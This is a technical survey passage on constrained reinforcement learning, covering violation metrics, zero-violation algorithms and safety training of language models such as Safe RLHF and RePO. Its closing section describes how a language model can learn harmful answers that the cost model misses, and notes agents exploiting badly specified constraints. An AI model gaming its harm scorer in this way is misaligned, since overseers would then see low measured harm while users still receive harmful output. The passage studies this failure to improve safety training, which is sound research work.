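When costs during training matter as well as the final policy, theorists describe learning over K episodes with two totals. Let $\pi_k$ be the policy in episode k and π* the best feasible policy. The regret is the return lost by not using π* from the start:

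$$\mathrm{Regret}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_k)\right)$$

The cumulative violation adds up the amounts by which expected costs exceed the limit. It has a signed version and a positive-only version:

$$V_{\text{signed}}=\max\left(0,\ \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(J_C(\pi_k)-d\right)\right)\qquad V_{\text{positive}}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\left(0,\ J_C(\pi_k)-d\right)$$

In the signed version, cautious episodes can cancel dangerous ones. The next table shows three ways to spend ten episodes under a limit of 25:

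| Policies | Signed violation | Positive-only violation | Expected episodes over 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cost exactly 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternate between costs of 45 and 5 | 0 | 100 | 5 |
| Cost 100 with probability 0.1, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The alternating policies have excesses of 20 and −20, which cancel in the signed sum. The positive-only sum counts just the five positive excesses. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) notes that such oscillation occurs in practice, as in the earlier examples with a changing multiplier.

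Counting only positive excesses doesn't reveal the costly episodes in the last row, because both versions use each policy's expected cost. The expected cost in that row is 10, so a learning algorithm could use that policy forever and have zero violation.

Many earlier algorithms guarantee that total regret and total constraint violation grow no faster than the square root of the number of episodes, K, apart from logarithmic factors. The average violation per episode then tends to zero, but the total can keep growing. Increasing K from 10,000 to a million multiplies the bound on total violation by about 10.

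### Learning with zero or bounded violation

*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) shows that an algorithm can do better with some prior knowledge. The paper considers tasks with finitely many states and actions, H steps per episode, and unknown transitions, rewards and costs.

In the stronger result, the algorithm starts with a policy $\pi_0$ whose expected cost $c_0$ is strictly below the limit. With any chosen probability below 1, every later policy also has an expected cost within the limit. Regret still grows only with the square root of K. Some prior information of this kind is necessary, because without any information about the task, no algorithm can guarantee that its first episode is safe.

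The method combines pessimism about costs with optimism about rewards:

1. Estimate the transitions, rewards and costs from all earlier episodes.
2. Raise each cost estimate by a margin that shrinks as the state and action receive more visits.
3. Run $\pi_0$ until its own pessimistic cost is below the midpoint between $c_0$ and d.
4. After that, consider every policy whose pessimistic cost is within d.
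5. Among these, run the one with the highest return when rewards also receive a bonus for uncertainty.

Pessimistic cost estimates keep the policy safe because its true cost is almost certainly lower than the estimate. Pessimism alone would leave the algorithm stuck with familiar actions, so the bonus leads it to try less familiar ones that are still provably safe. The resulting data shrink the safety margins and allow more policies.

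The bonus must be large because pessimism may rule out the best policy at first. Some mixture of that policy and $\pi_0$ is still allowed, and the bonus makes up for the return that the mixture loses. Both the bonus and the regret bound grow as $c_0$ gets closer to the limit.

When no safe policy is known, Liu and colleagues guarantee only that the total violation stays below a constant, however many episodes follow. A safe policy must still exist, and the algorithm must be given an expected cost $c_0$ that some safe policy achieves. This version uses optimistic estimates of both rewards and costs, but it lowers the cost limit by an amount roughly proportional to one over the square root of the episode number, and enforces the lowered limit with a multiplier.

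The guarantee applies to the signed sum of constraint violations, so early policies may exceed the cost limit if later ones make up for it by staying below. This is much weaker than a guarantee of zero violation, which matters for a robot near people because a later week of safe operation doesn't undo a collision.

### How cautious the algorithms are

The margins in these proofs are enormous even for tiny tasks. Take 5 states, 2 actions, 10 steps per episode, a limit of 5 and a known safe policy with a cost of 3. Suppose that policy always visits the same states, and that the designer plans ten million episodes and wants 95% confidence. The margin on each step's cost is then

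$$(1+H|S|)\sqrt{\frac{\log(16|S|^2|A|HK/\delta)}{N}}\approx 51\sqrt{\frac{28.1}{N}}$$

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, δ is 0.05, and N is the number of visits. The algorithm can stop using the safe policy only when its ten margins add up to less than 1, which takes about 7.3 million episodes. That is nearly three-quarters of the training.

The bounded-violation method needs even longer in this task. It lowers the limit by a margin that takes about 2.2 billion episodes to shrink to 1, half the safe policy's slack. The longer this takes, the larger the bound on total violation. The bound doesn't depend on K, but it is far too large to be useful for a training run of a million episodes.

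Later work reduced the regret bound for zero-violation learning. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds are:

| Algorithm | Regret bound |
|---|---|
| OptPess-LP, by Liu and colleagues (2021) | $H^3\sqrt{\lvert S\rvert^3\lvert A\rvert K}\,/\,(d-c_0)$ |
| DOPE, by Bura and colleagues (2022) | $H^3\sqrt{\lvert S\rvert^2\lvert A\rvert K}\,/\,(d-c_0)$ |
| DOPE+, by Yu and colleagues (2024) | $H^{2.5}\sqrt{\lvert S\rvert^2\lvert A\rvert K}\,/\,(d-c_0)$ |

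Yu and colleagues obtained their improvement by making the cost margin smaller. DOPE allows for the largest possible error in future cost at every step. But the total cost of an episode is at most H, so large random variations can't occur independently at every step. By bounding the variation over the whole episode, DOPE+ replaces a factor of 2H in the main part of the margin with 8√H. For 200 steps, the factor falls from 400 to about 113. Below 16 steps, the new factor is larger than the old one, and DOPE+ also has additional terms in its margin.

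If the safe policy's slack, $d-c_0$, grows in proportion to H, the DOPE+ bound is within a factor of √|S| of the best any algorithm can achieve.

### Limits on every step

All these guarantees limit expected cost over an episode. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, instead add up the excess cost of every state that the agent visits:

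$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\max\left(0,\ c(s_t^k)-\tau\right)$$

Here $s_t^k$ is the state at step t of episode k, and τ is the limit for a single step. Neither a safe step nor a safe episode can offset an unsafe step. In the running example, with a limit of 0.5, each costly episode adds 100 × 0.5 = 50 to the total.

Avoiding unsafe states requires planning ahead. A car driving fast towards a wall may still be in a safe state, but if it is too close to stop or turn away, every action leads to a crash. Xiong and colleagues' algorithm finds such states by working backwards from the last step. It marks a state as potentially unsafe if every action has some chance of leading to an unsafe or potentially unsafe state. Elsewhere, it chooses only among actions that avoid those states.

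The algorithm has no safe policy to start from, so it can't avoid violations altogether. It treats states and actions as safe until it has evidence that they are unsafe. The total violation grows no faster than the square root of the number of steps, apart from lower-order terms. If every unsafe state exceeds the limit by at least some fixed amount, the total stays bounded, because the algorithm can identify them after a limited number of visits.

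Requiring a policy to avoid unsafe states with certainty is demanding in a random environment. If every action on a slippery floor has a one-in-a-million chance of ending in a collision, no policy meets the requirement, whereas a limit on the probability of collision could allow that risk. Xiong and colleagues therefore have to assume that some policy can avoid unsafe states with certainty.

### From tables to neural networks

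The guarantees of zero or bounded violation depend on counting visits to each state and action. A robot with continuous position and speed almost never visits the same state twice, so most of its counts would stay at 0 or 1 and the margins would never shrink. Dividing the space into cells doesn't help much. A grid of 100 by 100 positions, 36 headings and 10 speeds has 3.6 million states. With 10 actions and episodes of 200 steps, Liu and colleagues' zero-violation method would have to solve a linear program with about 7.2 billion variables before each episode.

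A neural network can estimate costs in states it has never visited, but the tabular proofs don't bound the error of those estimates. CPO's bound doesn't cover this error either, because it assumes exact estimates. Disagreement between several networks can give a rough measure of uncertainty, but networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake.

OQ-SAC uses disagreement in this way, but when it collects data, it subtracts the uncertainty from the predicted cost, whereas Liu and colleagues' zero-violation method adds it. OQ-SAC therefore favours actions that might turn out to be safe. Tetteh and Fleming tested only the final policies for tail safety, which may be enough for training in a simulator. A robot learning among people would need to add the uncertainty and start from a policy already known to be safe, and even then there would be no proof that the added margin was large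 enough.

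## Language-model responses as episodes

Constrained reinforcement learning can also train a language model to give helpful answers while limiting harmful ones. Each answer is an episode, with a helpfulness score as the reward and a harm score as the cost. The timing of costs matters less here than for robots. The harder questions are what the limit averages over and how well the cost score measures harm.

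### Tokens as steps

A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time. The prompt is the starting state and each token is an action. The next state is the prompt plus everything written so far, so the transitions aren't random. The episode ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches a maximum length, such as 512 tokens. Reward and cost are usually assigned only at the last token, when other models score the whole response.

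The state contains every earlier token and therefore the time step, so the policy needs no extra time input. The length limit also causes little trouble, because a response that reaches it ends there and its future cost is zero.

Discounting would still distort the cost. With γ = 0.99, a cost of 1 on the last token counts as 0.37 at the start of a 100-token response and 0.05 at the start of a 300-token response, so a model could lower its discounted cost by writing longer harmful answers. Without discounting, the cost counts as 1 in both cases. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) nevertheless defines text generation as a discounted problem with an infinite horizon.

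Two problems remain even without a discount. The first is that a single score at the end doesn't show which of 300 tokens made the response harmful, so advantage estimates are noisy. The second, which the storeroom robot also had, is that an update changes which partial responses the model has to continue. If the model opens more answers with "Sure, here is how", it will more often reach states where harmful instructions come next, and the responses sampled before the update contain too few of those states.

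Agnihotri and colleagues propose using e-COP to train language models and image generators under safety constraints, but they report no language-model experiment. When each episode is a single response, e-COP's separate advantage function for each step would probably add little, since an undiscounted algorithm whose state includes the time already has one. The language-model chapter of Agnihotri's dissertation uses a different method, MOPO, which maximises one objective while keeping others above thresholds.

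### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), an early example of this approach, modifies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model trains on the reward model's scores. *Safe RLHF* collects separate feedback on helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers first marked each response as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm, and then ranked pairs of responses on each quality. For a question about how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer could rank higher for helpfulness and a refusal higher for harmlessness.

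The helpfulness rankings train the reward model. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels train a cost model, whose score C is positive for responses it classifies as harmful. The score corresponds to a probability of harm:

$$P(\text{harmful})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-C}}$$

A cost of 3 means a probability of about 95%, a cost of 0 means 50%, and a cost of −3 means about 5%.

Dai and colleagues first state the goal as a cost of at most 0 for every possible response. Since they saw no straightforward way to enforce this with reinforcement learning, they limited the average cost instead, to 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. They trained the language model with PPO and a multiplier, which changes by

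$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,(\bar C-d)$$

where $\bar C$ is a moving average of the cost, d is the limit and α is a learning rate. This rule keeps λ positive but makes it slow when it is small. With α = 0.04 and an average cost 2 over the limit, λ rises by about 0.08 from a value of 1, but by only 0.0008 from a value of 0.1.

Another questionable detail is that the printed loss clips the cost term with a minimum, whereas P3O uses a maximum. Once a high-cost token's probability rises above the clipping range, that term no longer pushes it back down. This may be only a notation error, because harmful answers did become rarer.

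"Safe RLHF" trained Alpaca-7B for three rounds, collecting new labels each time. From the second round, the training data included prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers. On the evaluation prompts, crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% for the final model. Human evaluators also found the final model more helpful, by 364 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 89% of comparisons.

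These results show that the whole procedure worked on this model, but not how much the constraint contributed, because the new prompts and labels could also have reduced harm. A more direct test compared the adjustable multiplier with seven fixed penalty weights, and according to GPT-4's judgements, none of the fixed weights improved helpfulness and harmlessness together as well as the multiplier did. Some evidence also supports labelling helpfulness and safety separately, as crowdworkers agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, but only 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. All the experiments used single questions and answers, not longer conversations.

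### Safe answers that offset harmful ones

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call the main weakness of the average limit "safety compensation". In their example, a model's answers to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, which is within a limit of 0 even though the second answer is harmful.

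The cost scale makes this worse. Lowering an answer's cost from −3 to −12 reduces its probability of harm by only about 5 percentage points, but frees 9 units of cost, enough to offset three answers with a cost of 3, each with a 95% probability of harm.

A cost of 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other would remove the negative scores. A limit of 0.05 would then mean that at most 5% of answers are harmful. But if 5% of prompts are about poisons, a model could answer all of them dangerously and remain within the limit.

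### Limits on every prompt

Peng and colleagues' remedy, rectified policy optimisation (RePO), penalises only the positive part of each answer's cost:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\left[R-\lambda\max(0,C)\right]$$

Here R is the reward, and the full objective also has a term that keeps the model close to its starting point. In the example with costs of −10 and 5, the average positive part is 2.5, so the penalty weight λ rises, whereas it would fall under the ordinary rule. Because λ never falls in RePO, Peng and colleagues cap it, at 15 for Alpaca-7B.

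In practice, RePO divides each batch into safe and unsafe answers. The update uses only the reward for safe answers and (reward − λ × cost) / (1 + λ) for unsafe ones, so at λ = 15 the cost has 15 times the weight of the reward. The division into safe and unsafe leaves no safety margin. An answer with a cost of −0.1 counts as safe, although the cost model's formula gives it a 48% probability of harm. A per-answer limit of −3 would be more cautious.

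The next table compares RePO with Safe RLHF and SACPO, which trains directly on preference data in separate stages for helpfulness and safety. Safe RLHF and SACPO limit the average cost to 0, but RePO applies that limit to every answer.

| Starting model | Method | Change in reward | Mean cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
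| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

Safe RLHF shows the averaging problem. On Llama3.2-3B, its mean cost was almost 7 below the limit, yet the same cost model classified 23% of its answers as unsafe. RePO had the highest share of safe answers on both models. SACPO's large gain in reward on Llama3.2-3B isn't comparable because its mean cost was over the limit.

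Peng and colleagues treat the comparison with Safe RLHF as a test of the positive-part penalty alone, but other things differed too. For Alpaca-7B, they used the model released after the first of Safe RLHF's three rounds. For Llama3.2-3B, they trained both versions themselves, but RePO's learning rate was 2.5 times as high. The results of a second experiment agree with those in the table. They trained on prompts for which Alpaca-7B already met the average limit, although nearly half its answers were unsafe. Training under the average limit did not improve safety further, while RePO reduced the number of unsafe answers.

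Neither method can enforce a limit on prompts outside its training data. RePO's constraint covers the prompts in that data, but the algorithm checks only the answers it samples. According to *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), many earlier methods settled for an average because they would otherwise have had to cover every possible response.

Giving every prompt its own multiplier would not solve this, because a new prompt would not have one yet. A network could predict the multiplier, as some methods for robots do for each state. But according to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), generalising between states amplifies the oscillations that multipliers already cause.

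Statistical guarantees are weaker. HC-RLHF, which *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists among the successors of Safe RLHF, replaces Safe RLHF's limit on average harm with a safety guarantee that holds with high confidence. Testing can also bound the rate of harmful answers. If 1,000 randomly chosen prompts produce none, the true rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. That still allows up to about 3,000 harmful answers per million similar prompts, and the bound doesn't apply when people search for prompts that produce them.

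### Limits on harm and refusal rates

*Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) limits a model that reads images and text to harmful answers on at most 10% of harmful requests and refusals on at most 10% of harmless ones. Without the second limit, the model could meet the first by refusing every request. Han used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and compares their scores. GRPO gives each response a single advantage, so it doesn't need a network to predict costs partway through a response.

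A small open model estimated the probabilities of harm and refusal, and its estimates decided what the limits enforced. A multiplier stops changing only when the estimated rate equals the limit, or when the multiplier reaches zero or its cap. If it settles in between, then

$$\text{true rate}=\text{limit}-\text{bias}$$

where the bias is the estimated rate minus the true rate. The scorer put the average probability of refusal at 18% when the labelled rate was 2%, a bias of 16 percentage points. Meeting the 10% limit would have required a true refusal rate of −6%. The refusal multiplier therefore kept rising and worked against the limit on harm.

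Han corrected the scores using about 200 labelled responses for each question put to the scorer. The corrected scores control the multipliers and penalties, while the original scores still rank responses in the reward. Each row in the next table is an average of three runs. HADES is a set of harmful requests whose intent is hidden in images, and it was not used in training or calibration.

| Training | Harm, held-out prompts | Refusals, 100 harmless queries | Harm, HADES |
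|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 8.9% | 1.3% | 28.9% |
| Limits, original scores | 7.6% | 2.7% | 23.6% |
| Limits, corrected scores | 4.8% | 4.0% | 12.8% |

Correcting the scores lowered harm in every run but led to a few more refusals. Han's main figure for refusals, at most 2%, includes 300 easier queries. Instructing the untrained model to decline harmful requests reduced harm to 5.0%, but it then refused 25% of the same 100 harmless queries.

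The figures don't test the 10% limit, because the limit applied to training prompts that Han chose for their difficulty. The model trained without limits was already below 10% on the held-out prompts, while the best model was above 10% on HADES. A stated rate has a clear meaning only for the prompts used to measure it during training.

Standard GRPO also cancels the multiplier, because it divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt. Suppose two responses to a harmful request have harm scores of 0.2 and 0.6, and the reward is 1 − (1 + λ) times the score. With λ = 0 the rewards are 0.8 and 0.4, and with λ = 4 they are 0 and −2. After standardisation, the advantages are 1 and −1 in both cases. When the scores were corrected but this standardisation was kept, harm was 10.2%, no better than without limits. The results in the table come from a version that standardises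 reward and cost separately before applying the multiplier.

### Tasks with many steps

A language model that uses tools may take dozens of actions in one task, such as searching files, running code and sending messages. A limit on each response doesn't guarantee the same limit for the whole task. If every action has a 0.1% chance of causing harm, independently of the others, a task with 50 actions has a 4.9% chance of causing harm. A task can also be harmful when no single action is, for instance if an agent reads a private address in one step and posts it in another.

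*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) describes tool-using agents trained under limits on the tokens, tool calls or steps used over an entire task. The limits did not cover harm. The agents' input included the remaining allowance at every turn, and training used no discount.

Pooling tasks with different limits also lets unused calls on some tasks offset violations on others. If half the tasks allow 10 tool calls and half allow 50, an agent that always makes 20 calls stays below the average limit of 30 but exceeds the limit on half the tasks. Lamb and colleagues therefore included methods that learn a separate penalty for each limit. They also compared a reward of 0 for exceeding the limit with a reward of −1. If failure within the limit also earns 0, an agent that can't finish within the limit has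 a reason to stop only when exceeding it earns −1.

Training with penalties for exceeding the limit substantially improved both compliance and success within it, compared with training on task success alone. The gains extended to limits the agents hadn't seen in training. The fixed reward of −1 generally produced the best compliance, while a penalty that grew smoothly with the excess most often produced the highest success at a given limit.

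This is promising for constraints on harm, but harm is harder to limit than tool calls. A program can count calls exactly, whereas the harm from a deleted file may not be apparent until much later. Telling an agent how much harm it is still allowed to cause could also encourage it to use the allowance.

The closest work on physical harm trains robot controllers that take images and written instructions as input. SafeVLA reduced cumulative safety costs while maintaining task success, according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026). *SafeDojo* (2026) trains such a controller in a learned simulation of the robot's surroundings. It constrains expected discounted cost, but counts a test run as a safe success only if the robot completes the task without a collision. The mismatch between a discounted training objective and an episodic test therefore also occurs in these longer tasks.

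Tests of tool-using agents have begun to distinguish task success from safety. *AgentBoundary* (2026) reports task success, unsafe behaviour and excessive refusal separately, and counts a forbidden action even if the agent only proposes it. *LCO* (2026) has a language model read an agent's whole record of actions and look for attempts to get around safeguards, including failed ones.

### When the cost model is wrong

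All these methods for limiting harmful text use a model to score harm, so satisfying the constraint shows only that the measured cost is low. Safe RLHF's combined cost model, trained on data from all three rounds, matched human safety labels 85.8% of the time and ranked pairs correctly 70.4% of the time. Other researchers still use this model, for example to score harm in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

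Training can hide such errors. Suppose 50 of a language model's 100 answers are harmful, and the cost model detects 43 of them. If training eliminates the kinds of answer that the cost model detects and leaves the rest, the measured rate of harmful answers falls to zero while 7 are still harmful. The true rate could rise if the language model learns to write the undetected kinds more often. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) warns that agents can also exploit badly specified constraints.

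An independent judge can reveal part of the problem. For Alpaca-7B trained with RePO, GPT-4o rated 72% of answers as safe, while the cost model used in training rated 96% as safe. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because about four-fifths of GPT-4o's prompts came from other test sets, where Peng and colleagues suspected the cost model would be inaccurate.

Han provides a cleaner comparison because two judges rated the same answers. In one run with corrected scores, the judge that read only the text rated 7.1% of answers harmful, and the judge that also saw the images rated 12.6% harmful. A human annotator who labelled 200 answers agreed more closely with the text judge, but that judge still missed 28% of the answers the annotator considered harmful. Correcting the scores lowered the harm rate under both judges, so the evidence for the improvement is stronger than the evidence for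 any particular rate.
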